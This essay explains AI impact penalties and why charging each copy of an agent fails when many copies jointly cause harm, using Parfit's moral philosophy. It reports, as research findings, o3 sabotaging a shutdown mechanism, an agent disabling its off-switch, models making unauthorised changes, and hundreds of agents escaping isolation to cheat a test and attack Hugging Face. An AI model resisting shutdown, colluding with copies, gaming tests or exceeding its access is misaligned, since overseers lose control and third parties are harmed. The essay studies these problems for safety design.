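# How to charge one copy of an AI agent for harm that many copies cause together

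## Impact penalties and the problem of many copies

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward, the score its designers use to train or steer it, in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. An agent is any system that acts toward a goal with some independence, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that browses the web. Researchers in AI safety proposed these penalties in the 2010s to stop agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid, but worked them out for one agent at a time. Companies now run many copies of the same agent at once, each with the same instructions and the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). When a thousand copies do the same harmful thing, the total harm can be large even if no single copy makes a difference to it. In that case, a penalty on each copy's own impact restrains none of them.

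The damage here is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require and that the designers left out of the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If only the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and an intact vase earns nothing. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed penalising change to the environment in general. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the present state of the world may already reflect what people want. They also noted that change is only a proxy for what designers care about, which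 is harm to other people's interests (a negative externality, in economic terms), and that a side effect everybody likes needs no penalty.

Current agents still cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked every change they made against what the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the model to forward Alice's email about a plan, two emails fit, and the model forwards one without asking which. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The study counted unauthorised changes but did not measure how much harm each one did.

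### The penalty and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the goal of a low-impact agent as

U = u − μR

where u is the reward for the task, R is the penalty for changing the world, and μ is a weight that sets how much the penalty counts against the task. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the agent can get close to without much difficulty, so that no gain on the task is ever big enough to pay for an enormous R. Choosing μ is harder. Designers could begin with a value so large that the agent does nothing and then lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe. A million small reductions might leave the agent idle, and the next one might carry it past the useful range and into the dangerous one.

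Computing R requires a baseline, an imagined world to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the agent on. To make this concrete, they had the start signal run through a wire in a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent forecasts the future given that the signal got through and again given that it did not, and R grows with the gap between the two forecasts. In one version, the designers describe the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and R is the largest difference in the probability that the two forecasts give to any combination of values. R compares forecasts rather than actual outcomes because small acts can have large effects by accident. If an agent serves a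 capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and that one vote swings an election, the consequence is huge. But Armstrong and Levinstein did not think the breakfast should count as high impact, since many other small things could have swung so close a race.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) later separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure, the rule for how far the actual world has moved from the baseline. They used small simulated worlds to show how a bad choice of either one produces bad behaviour. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent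 does nothing, that reason disappears, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

The do-nothing baseline may also lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this by comparing each action, at every step, with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can also be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash.

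Krakovna and colleagues called their measure of deviation relative reachability. Some earlier methods had looked only at whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, which yields the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability takes in every state s that the world could be in:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, the sum is over all states, and reach(x, s) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. A state adds to the penalty if the agent can no longer reach it, or can reach it less easily than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach do not reduce the penalty. In a test where the agent had to move a box out of its path, pushing the box into a corner closed off more states than pushing it sideways, so the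 penalty was lower for the slightly longer, reversible route.

Turner and colleagues measured impact by changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals instead of its ability to reach states, and called the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions to stand in for whatever people may later want the agent to do. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty is the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing) to keep its scale comparable across situations. Breaking a vase, for example, lowers the attainable total for every goal that involves vases. The absolute value penalises gains in ability as much as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better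 able to pursue nearly every goal and harder to correct. In gridworlds (simulated rooms made of squares), Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. The simplest version still disabled its off-switch, because a comparison one step ahead understated the delayed effect.

By 2026 researchers had applied impact penalties to language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept the form of the attainable-utility penalty, took the scores from a panel of weaker overseers, and adjusted the penalty's weight automatically after each violation. But Naiff and Goel (2023) had found in *Low-impact agency* that even the definition of low impact was unsettled, and tuning the weight better does not settle it.

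### A thousand copies and one website

Suppose 1,000 copies of a web agent, each on an errand for its own user, all send requests to a website that volunteers run. Let the damage curve D(n) be the total harm, in dollars, when n copies act. The website copes with fewer than 400 copies, so D(n) is 0 for any n below 400. At 400 the website goes down, and the outage costs $1,000 however many more copies join in. This is a threshold curve. Harm could also grow in proportion to the number of copies, or faster, or slower, and still come to $1,000 when all 1,000 act.

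Now charge one copy for its impact in the way the penalties above suggest, by comparing the actual world with one in which this copy did nothing. The result is the leave-one-out charge, also called the marginal charge:

D(1,000) − D(999) = $1,000 − $1,000 = $0

With R = 0, the agent's goal U = u − μR reduces to U = u. Raising μ does not help because μR is still zero, so each copy sends its requests exactly as it would with no penalty. This is true of all 1,000 copies, so their penalties total zero even though together they cause a $1,000 outage. If all of them had stayed away, the volunteers would have saved D(1,000) − D(0) = $1,000.

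The outage was overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. Four hundred copies would have been enough to take the website down, and 1,000 took part, so removing any one copy would have changed nothing. The website would have stayed up only if at least 601 copies had held off.

The average charge, D(n)/n, divides the harm evenly among the copies. Each copy is charged $1,000/1,000 = $1, and the charges add up to the harm. If μ is 1 and the errand is worth less than $1, every copy holds back and the outage never happens. But no single copy causes $1 of harm. If one copy holds back while the other 999 go ahead, the website still goes down, and one user loses an errand for no benefit to anyone.

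The leave-one-out charge fails because the do-nothing baseline excludes whatever would have happened without the agent, which is also what made that baseline attractive. In the sushi restaurant, the agent should pay nothing for the customer's meal, because the customer would have eaten anyway. The charge for any one copy treats the other 999 copies like the customer. It assumes they would act the same way without that copy, so it subtracts whatever harm they would have caused anyway. Using the starting state as the baseline doesn't help, because each copy would then pay for the outage whether or not it sent its requests, and the penalty would still give it no reason to hold back.

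Relative reachability can assign almost no penalty to harm that many copies cause together, even when no copy is redundant. Suppose there are ten vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and each state counts simply as reachable or not. An agent that acts alone and breaks one vase makes half of the states unreachable, so its penalty is 0.5. Now suppose ten copies each break a different vase, and each copy's penalty is calculated against a baseline in which the other nine vases are broken regardless. Only two states are reachable in that baseline, and the copy eliminates one of them, so its penalty is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The ten penalties sum to about 0.01, whereas a single agent that broke all ten vases would receive a penalty of 0.999. The copies' total is so small because the measure gives less and less weight to each further loss.

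Armstrong and Levinstein described this problem in 2015. Their list of known issues includes the risk that a series of low-impact AIs, each making its own decisions, would "end up having a large impact even if no specific AI does so". They proposed a remedy, which they called a patch. Naiff and Goel recount a related loophole that Armstrong described later. Attainable utility preservation bases its penalty on what the agent itself can do, so an agent can gain power without being penalised by building a second agent and leaving it to act on its own. In the website example, the problem arises even though the 1,000 copies do not coordinate and none of them needs to be looking for a way around the penalty.

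A thousand is a modest number by current standards. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Aditya Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. They may not all have run the same model on the same instructions, so the number of exact copies could be much lower. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) adds that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and that Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed that month. If a monitor checked only one action at a time, none of the requests to the volunteers' website would obviously warrant blocking. Anthropic says it also built its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

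## Choosing what to remove: one copy, a fleet or all of them

Redundancy reduced each copy's charge for the website outage to $0, but it is only one of four reasons why a copy of a harmful agent can score near zero, and each reason needs a different repair:

- The penalty ignores small amounts. Each copy costs the volunteers $1, and the penalty counts nothing below $5.
- Other copies make this one redundant. It stays away, and the remaining 999 still take the website down.
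- Another copy would replace it. It drops its errand, and the scheduling software gives the same errand to a fresh copy.
- The baseline already contains the damage. The copy arrives after the website has gone down, so its requests change nothing.

### Small shares and tolerances

Designers have good reason to ignore small effects, because every action changes something and an agent penalized for every change couldn't do anything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare worlds only by coarse variables. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of them, because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on, but the whole county's consumption could be, if the AI's share is likely to disappear in the noise. This works as intended for one AI, but a thousand AIs could raise the county's consumption noticeably while each one's share still disappeared in the noise.

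A small share of the harm does not by itself make the method fail. Suppose harm grows in proportion to the number of copies, D(n) = n, so that each copy costs the volunteers $1 whatever the others do. Suppose also that each errand is worth $0.60 to its user and the penalty's weight μ is 1. A single agent that ran all 1,000 errands would score $600 − $1,000 = −$400, so it would not run them. Each of 1,000 copies with one errand would score $0.60 − $1 = −$0.40, so it would not run its errand either. Splitting the work here divides the benefit and the harm by the same number, so it cannot turn a loss into a gain.

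A tolerance breaks this symmetry. If the penalty counts any harm below $5 as zero, the single agent still holds back, because its $1,000 of harm is above the limit. But each copy scores +$0.60, because only its benefit counts, and goes ahead. Together the copies produce $600 of benefit and $1,000 of harm. Designers who need a tolerance can avoid this by applying it to the copies' total harm.

### When removing one copy really changes nothing

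The other three causes remain even if the penalty counts every cent, because the harm is the same with or without this copy.

When a redundant copy stays away, the other 999 still run their own errands, so the number acting falls from 1,000 to 999. If the copy is replaceable, another acts because it did not, and the number stays at 1,000. Replacement therefore makes the charge zero for any damage curve. Even if each copy costs the volunteers exactly $1, the charge is D(1,000) − D(1,000) = $0. A designer can distinguish redundancy from replacement by counting how many copies reach the website when one declines.

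Turner and colleagues restart the baseline at every step, so it ignores all earlier actions, as Lindner and colleagues point out. It also includes whatever state other agents have left behind. Suppose the copies arrive one at a time and the comparison covers only the moment of each request. The first 399 copies pay nothing, the 400th pays $1,000, and the last 600 pay nothing because the website is already down. Starting the baseline before the first request helps only if the designer also leaves the other copies' requests out of it.

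### Copy, fleet, model or developer

The designer therefore has to decide how many copies to remove at once. The table gives the charge for groups of different sizes when all 1,000 copies have acted.

| Copies removed | Copies left | Charge if the outage needs 400 copies | Charge if harm is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | $0 | $1 |
| 100 | 900 | $0 | $100 |
| 300 | 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 700 | 300 | $1,000 | $700 |
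| 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If harm is proportional to the number of copies, a fleet pays exactly what its copies would have paid separately, so the choice of unit hardly matters. It matters a lot when the harm happens only above a threshold. Suppose one operator (a person or business that deploys the agent) runs 700 copies and another runs 300. The larger operator pays for the whole outage and the smaller one pays nothing, although every copy did the same thing. If ten operators ran 100 copies each, none would pay. The larger operator could also escape its bill by splitting its fleet between two companies.

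Removing every copy always recovers the full $1,000, but it produces one bill for the whole population without settling how to divide it. Another method could charge each copy for the harm that would result if every copy acted as it does, which would be $1,000 each. Removing all copies of one model may not remove the errands, because users can take them to a rival's model. The replacement problem then recurs, with one developer's model replacing another's.

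Lawyers have a related problem when they ask which AI caused a harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides this problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties every action of an AI to a human principal, the person or company behind it, much as banks must tie transactions to identifiable customers. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a sanction falls on the unit whose behaviour it is meant to change.

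Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what either twin does wrong. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on, and Anna may even confess to what Betty did. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

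Thin identity is enough to bill an operator, but a penalty inside the agent's own objective depends on thick identity. If each copy's objective covers only its own errand, penalizing a copy changes what it does, but if the copies share the aim of getting all the errands done, penalizing one may only move its errand to another.

There is little evidence on which description fits current models. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. But the added words also made the shutdown sound final, which alone could explain the increase.

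The proposed remedy is a new legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would act only through a digital certificate and would pay for harm from its own assets. This would draw a clear line around each fleet, but it would not solve the problem of redundancy. Ten such entities with 100 copies each would still each have a leave-one-out charge of $0. An entity may respond to a charge and still be too small for its removal to prevent the harm.

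### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. For the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed the records of about 1,300 agents. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

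The attack grew out of a wider effort to cheat on the test. The investigators judged that the agents together reached milestones in that effort that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run.

A typical participant's effect was probably close to zero. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. At most about 50 held back or joined late, and the attack went ahead anyway. Agents also duplicated each other's work, and one that handed out hundreds of assignments remarked on "too many duplicate efforts". If any one of the 700 had stayed out, agents already doing similar work or newly arriving could have taken its place.

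For a few agents, the effect of removal is harder to judge. One agent made the discovery that started the attack, and hundreds of others switched to it after another agent confirmed the finding. Without the discoverer, the attack might never have happened, or it might have started a little later, since other agents were working on the same target. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended, but it is unclear whether the coordinators were essential, because many other runs had also ended by then and the attack had yielded nothing useful for cheating. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop to both the ended runs and the lack of results.

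Only an experiment could separate these possibilities, such as running the same test again without one agent. None of the seven questions that the investigators agreed with OpenAI covered what would have happened without a particular agent. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. The summaries may therefore overstate both the group's effect and the coordinators' importance.

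The choice of unit would have made some difference, because the remaining 5% or so of the agents, perhaps 35 of the 700, were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing every copy of the unreleased model would have left these running, whereas removing everything OpenAI ran would have removed them too. Thin identity was easy to establish because one company had launched all the agents.

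The evidence for thick identity was less clear. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, so they resembled the twins who are happy if either succeeds. A penalty on each agent's own score would do little to deter agents like that. But the agents that recruited for these experiments often looked for others with little of their budget left, and one recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose. Such agents gave up little by taking part, so their sacrifices are weak evidence that the agents shared a goal.

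### Judging each copy as if the others were off

A designer can change what each copy assumes about the rest instead of removing more copies. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed that each AI be indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others and judge its own impact as if they were off.

The remedy works well when the damage others do hides a copy's own. In the ten-vase example, each copy's penalty rises from about 0.001 to 0.5 because its baseline now has ten intact vases instead of one. The ten penalties sum to 5, about five times what a single agent would receive for breaking all the vases, but each copy at least has a reason to be careful.

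The remedy doesn't help the website if it takes 400 copies to cause the outage. A copy that assumes it is alone pays the add-one-in charge, D(1) − D(0), which is again $0 because one copy's requests do no harm.

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this gap with an example in which the designers want a large impact. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth changes the world enormously. So the designers use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to give the correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to give the correct y-coordinate. Each considers only the case in which the other is off, even if the other is almost certainly on. In that case the laser would miss because it lacks the second coordinate, so giving the first has little impact. Both AIs therefore answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid.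 Two acts that each look harmless have a huge effect together, and the calculation would be the same if that effect were bad, so the 1,000 requests to the website would also pass.

The arrangement also fails if the AIs can observe each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are mobile robots, and Alice sees Bob at work. Alice must still act as if Bob were off, so it has to find another explanation for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect these explanations to become complicated and the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

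A web agent could have a milder version of the same problem. A copy may notice that the website is slow because hundreds of other copies are using it. If it has to assume that those copies are off, it may attribute the delay to human visitors. It would then count the other copies' load as part of the baseline, and its own requests would again look redundant. The Hugging Face incident shows that keeping copies from observing one another may not be practical either.

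Part of this trouble comes from asking the agent to believe something false. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein mention that designers could use counterfactual suppositions instead of conditional probabilities. A copy could then accept that 999 other copies are active and still calculate what its requests would have done if the others had been off. That would remove the strange explanations, but the charge for the website would still be $0.

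They also considered letting an AI learn general ideas of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for the case where the other AI is off, and then apply them when it is on. But a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on, also perfectly fits the case where it is off. They knew of no easy way to exclude such rules.

### Marginal risk and Claude's constitution

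A developer faces the same choice of baseline when deciding whether to release a new model. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with public models. This is a leave-one-out charge applied to a whole model instead of one copy.

Suppose a developer may release any model that raises a given risk by no more than 5% over the models already available. Twenty successive releases that each raise it by 4% would all pass, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Together they would more than double the risk, since 1.04²⁰ is about 2.19. A limit measured from a fixed starting point would apply to the total increase.

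Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If an equally capable model is public and nobody can recall it, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives its users of some benefit. The argument is weaker when the other model is only expected to appear. Anthropic's strategy depends on such an expectation. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's work as a bet that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. This is the replacement argument made by a developer, and it holds only to the extent that rivals would have gone as far and as fast without Anthropic.

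A developer cannot decide what its rivals do, but a designer who trains a model shapes the behaviour of all its copies at once. The leave-one-out charge holds the behaviour of the other 999 copies fixed, even though it is part of the designer's decision.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude uses both ways of looking at harm. It lists counterfactual impact as one of eight factors that affect how much weight a potential harm deserves, and gives the example of a request for freely available information. Anthropic thinks it is probably fine for Claude to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, partly because the information is easy to find. But it wants Claude to be more hesitant about giving step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

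Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, which makes its decisions about how to respond "more like *policies* than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. Anthropic adds that thinking in policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It also warns that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

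In the exercise with 1,000 users, the dangerous users intend harm and each causes it separately. In the website example, every user is harmless and the damage comes from the combination of their errands. Thinking in policies still helps, because a copy that asks what would happen if every copy with such an errand went ahead can foresee the outage, if it knows roughly how many copies there are. But if it concludes that all of them should stay away, 399 users lose errands that would have done no harm.

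Anthropic comes closest to the problem of many copies when it discusses seizures of power. These have traditionally needed many hands, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, "perhaps many", of these hands, and to refuse as well. One soldier's refusal may change nothing if another soldier will take his place, so a leave-one-out calculation would give it no value. Copies that share weights are more likely to refuse together, and a joint refusal could be large enough to matter.

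## Whether a copy that made no difference should be charged

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether an act can be wrong because of a harm that would have happened anyway. Judges have faced a version of this question when deciding who pays for an injury. Their arguments were about people and companies, but they also apply to 1,000 copies that take down a website when 400 would have been enough.

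### Parfit's case against equal shares

The average charge of $1 per copy is based on what the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the share-of-the-total view, which is that each member of a group produces an equal part of whatever the group produces. Parfit rejected this view because people who followed it would save fewer lives.

In his first example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform is enough to lift them out. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten lives elsewhere. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so the fifth person should apparently join. But the other four would have saved the miners without him, so his joining saves no one and the ten people elsewhere die.

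Parfit considered two repairs. The first subtracts from the fifth rescuer's share whatever he takes away from the others' shares. Each of the other four drops from 25 lives to 20, a loss of 20 in all, so his net share is zero and he should go and save the ten. The second adds whatever a rescuer contributes to the others' shares. It deals with a mission for which only four people are available, one of whom could save fifty lives elsewhere. His share of the mission is 25 lives, yet if he leaves, a hundred people die so that fifty can live. His presence raises the other three's shares from zero to 25 each, and adding those 75 lives brings his total to 100. After both repairs, each rescuer gets credit for the whole difference his own act makes, so the credit is no longer divided among them. Parfit therefore counted an act as harmful only if people suffer more harm than they would have without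 it.

This is the leave-one-out charge. The table compares it with the equal share when the website goes down at 400 copies.

| Copies acting | Equal share per copy | Leave-one-out charge per copy | Sum of leave-one-out charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $2.50 | $1,000 | $400,000 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

The equal share gives a copy the wrong incentive in both rows. With 400 copies acting, one whose errand is worth $3 would pay $2.50 and go ahead, although staying away would save the volunteers $1,000. With 1,000 acting, a copy whose errand is worth $0.60 would give up the errand without saving the volunteers anything. But the leave-one-out charges add up to 400 times the damage in the first case and to nothing in the second. Parfit saw no objection to giving four rescuers credit for the same hundred lives, because he wanted to know what each person should do, and for that purpose the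 credits don't have to add up to the number of lives saved.

### Acts that harm only together

If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, Parfit's rule implies that neither shooter harmed him, because he would have died from the other shot. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He added that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm.

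Parfit then had to say who belongs to the group that does the harm. The man would have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that does not make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit answered that the group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works for two shooters. For the website, the smallest such group has 601 members, and any 601 of the 1,000 copies would do. Each copy therefore belongs to an enormous number of these groups, and no single group is responsible. Parfit noticed the same difficulty when five people stand on a platform that needs four.

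Parfit dealt with this problem by looking at what people know when they act. Suppose a thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert, and the cart is full. Someone who arrives with another pint has no reason to add it, because the group of helpers is already large enough. He stated this rule only for benefits. If it also held for harms, a copy that knew 400 others were on their way would have no reason to stay away, and neither would any other copy that knew the same.

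### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit's best-known example of joint harm begins with a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

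Parfit offered two explanations of why these Harmless Torturers act wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, which is a great deal of suffering in total. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group who together cause agony, an explanation that works even if pain cannot get worse unnoticeably.

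To choose between them, Parfit imagined a torturer who acts alone. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce, and he presses the button once. He belongs to no group, so if he acts wrongly, it must be because of the total suffering he adds. In 1984, Parfit was inclined to think that he does act wrongly, but so many people disagreed that Parfit preferred to rely on what groups do together. In a later printing of the chapter, *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, he instead preferred to rely on the effects of single acts, because he could not see why it should matter whether a person adds to harm caused by other people or by nature.

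McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, agrees that collaboration makes no difference, but he thinks the total suffering isn't all that matters. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand victims of their own, so that a million people each feel one slight pain. Each person giving shocks causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer does, yet McMahan judges their acts less wrong. He argues that the torturer's act is so serious because it adds to agony, whatever the source of the rest of the agony. By the same reasoning, a copy that sends requests to a struggling website would do the same wrong whether the other traffic came from other copies or from human visitors.

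These examples apply most directly to the proportional damage curve, D = n, where each copy adds $1 of harm. If that $1 is spread evenly over a thousand visitors, each loses a tenth of a cent. The leave-one-out charge is still $1 unless a tolerance cuts it to zero. The torturers example is therefore an argument against tolerances, but it doesn't support charging a copy for an outage to which it added nothing.

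In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that nobody should ignore slight, unnoticed harms, such as those the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak may have caused, but called his main arguments "highly questionable". Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, considers judging harm by measurement and theory instead of by what victims feel. A victim who cannot feel one more turn of the switch could still see its effect on a voltmeter. A website's operator could use server logs in the same way.

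### Why Parfit changed his mind

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew his appeal to the effects of sets of acts. He wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". His main reason was that he had confused two senses of "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the facts, and subjectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given what there is reason to believe at the time.

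He illustrated the difference with another group of miners, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B as the water rises. Closing the first gate saves ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second gate does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. Closing the third gate is subjectively right, because closing either of the others would save only five on average. Yet it is certain to be objectively wrong, because closing one of the others would have saved ten.

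Parfit then returned to the two shooters and said that, objectively, they acted wrongly together but neither did individually. In the book he had wrongly inferred that each acted wrongly from the fact that they did so together. Acting wrongly in the objective sense carries no blame, though. Each man had reason to believe that his shot would kill, so each acted wrongly in the ordinary, subjective sense, and we can explain why without mentioning the group.

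The case is harder when each man knows that the other will shoot. If they agreed on it beforehand, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because the agreement made the other's shot more likely. If they did not agree, the answer depends on how certain they were. If holding back requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too, each person ought to do it, because it cannot make things worse and might make them better. Where there is no such chance, Parfit considered people's motives, and he accepted that someone who makes a sacrifice to hold back may only make the outcome slightly worse.

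That last case describes the website if each errand is worth $0.60. The best outcome is for 399 copies to act, which brings in $239.40 without an outage, compared with a net loss of $400 when all 1,000 act. But if a copy is certain that at least 400 others will act, staying away would lose its user $0.60 without preventing the outage. On Parfit's later view, that copy does nothing wrong by acting, although the copies together do something wrong. If it is uncertain what the others will do, it has to weigh the value of the errand against a small chance of triggering the outage, and it may still deserve a charge on that basis.

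Parfit did not worry about what groups ought to do, for the practical reason that only individuals make decisions. This is only partly true for copies of one agent, because the designer's earlier decision shaped all of theirs. If the designer had trained the agent to limit its visits, the outage would not have happened, so the designer's single act made a difference of $1,000. Applied strictly, Parfit's later view would charge the designer the full amount and each copy nothing.

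He also gave a reason why a charge of $1 might be useful even if no copy deserves it. He thought people may find it hard to take the effects of an act seriously when those effects are spread thinly, and that it may help them to remember that they belong to a group that does great harm. A designer could likewise use the average charge to produce better behaviour.

The draft also contains Parfit's most direct objection to dividing a total. He wrote that a person's share is an acceptable measure only where the average effect of the acts equals the marginal effect, and that where they differ the marginal effect should count. Blame has no fixed total to divide, since two murderers who kill the same man do not each deserve half the blame that one would deserve for killing him alone. But the volunteers' repair bill is $1,000 however many copies were at fault, so if the charge is meant to cover the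 bill, the shares have to add up to that amount.

### Participation, causal tendency and intention

Several philosophers think that each of the two shooters acts wrongly, but deny that this is because he belongs to a group. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, applies Parfit's own test of harm to the pair of shots, comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the pair of shots had not occurred, one of the men might still have fired and killed the victim, so it is unclear whether the pair harms the victim. A similar doubt applies to the copies, since "if they had not all acted" could mean that none acted or that 999 did.

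Petersson thinks each act is wrong because it tends to cause the harm, meaning that it starts a process that would end in the harm if nothing interfered. Each shooter fired a bullet that would have killed on its own, so each shot is wrong because of its own causal role, even though it didn't change the outcome. Other considerations can outweigh the wrong. If one shot also saved somebody else's life, Petersson would call it right on balance, though it would keep its bad feature.

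A copy of the web agent fits this account less neatly, because its requests alone would never bring down the website. It qualifies only if the account is read more loosely, so that an act counts if it plays some part in the process that produces the harm. On that reading, each copy that adds to the load before the site fails bears some responsibility, but a copy that arrives afterward bears none. If belonging to the group were enough, the late copy would be responsible too.

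Spiekermann proposes, only as a sketch, that an act is wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together make a noticeable difference, provided there is some chance that all the others in the set will happen and some chance that none of them will. He developed the idea to deal with harm that grows by imperceptible steps, such as the torturers' shocks. If the other acts are already fixed, as when 999 torturers have pressed their buttons and cannot undo it, he thinks the last torturer's act is irrelevant and so not wrong. He also reports that the philosopher Frank Jackson would excuse even Parfit's two assassins, as long as each is certain to shoot and neither depends on the other.

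If Spiekermann's proposal is extended to the outage, the question is whether 601 copies might all act or all hold back. The chance that so many of 1,000 strangers would hold back together may be tiny. It is much larger for copies that share weights, so the proposal gives a stronger reason to charge them than a crowd of people.

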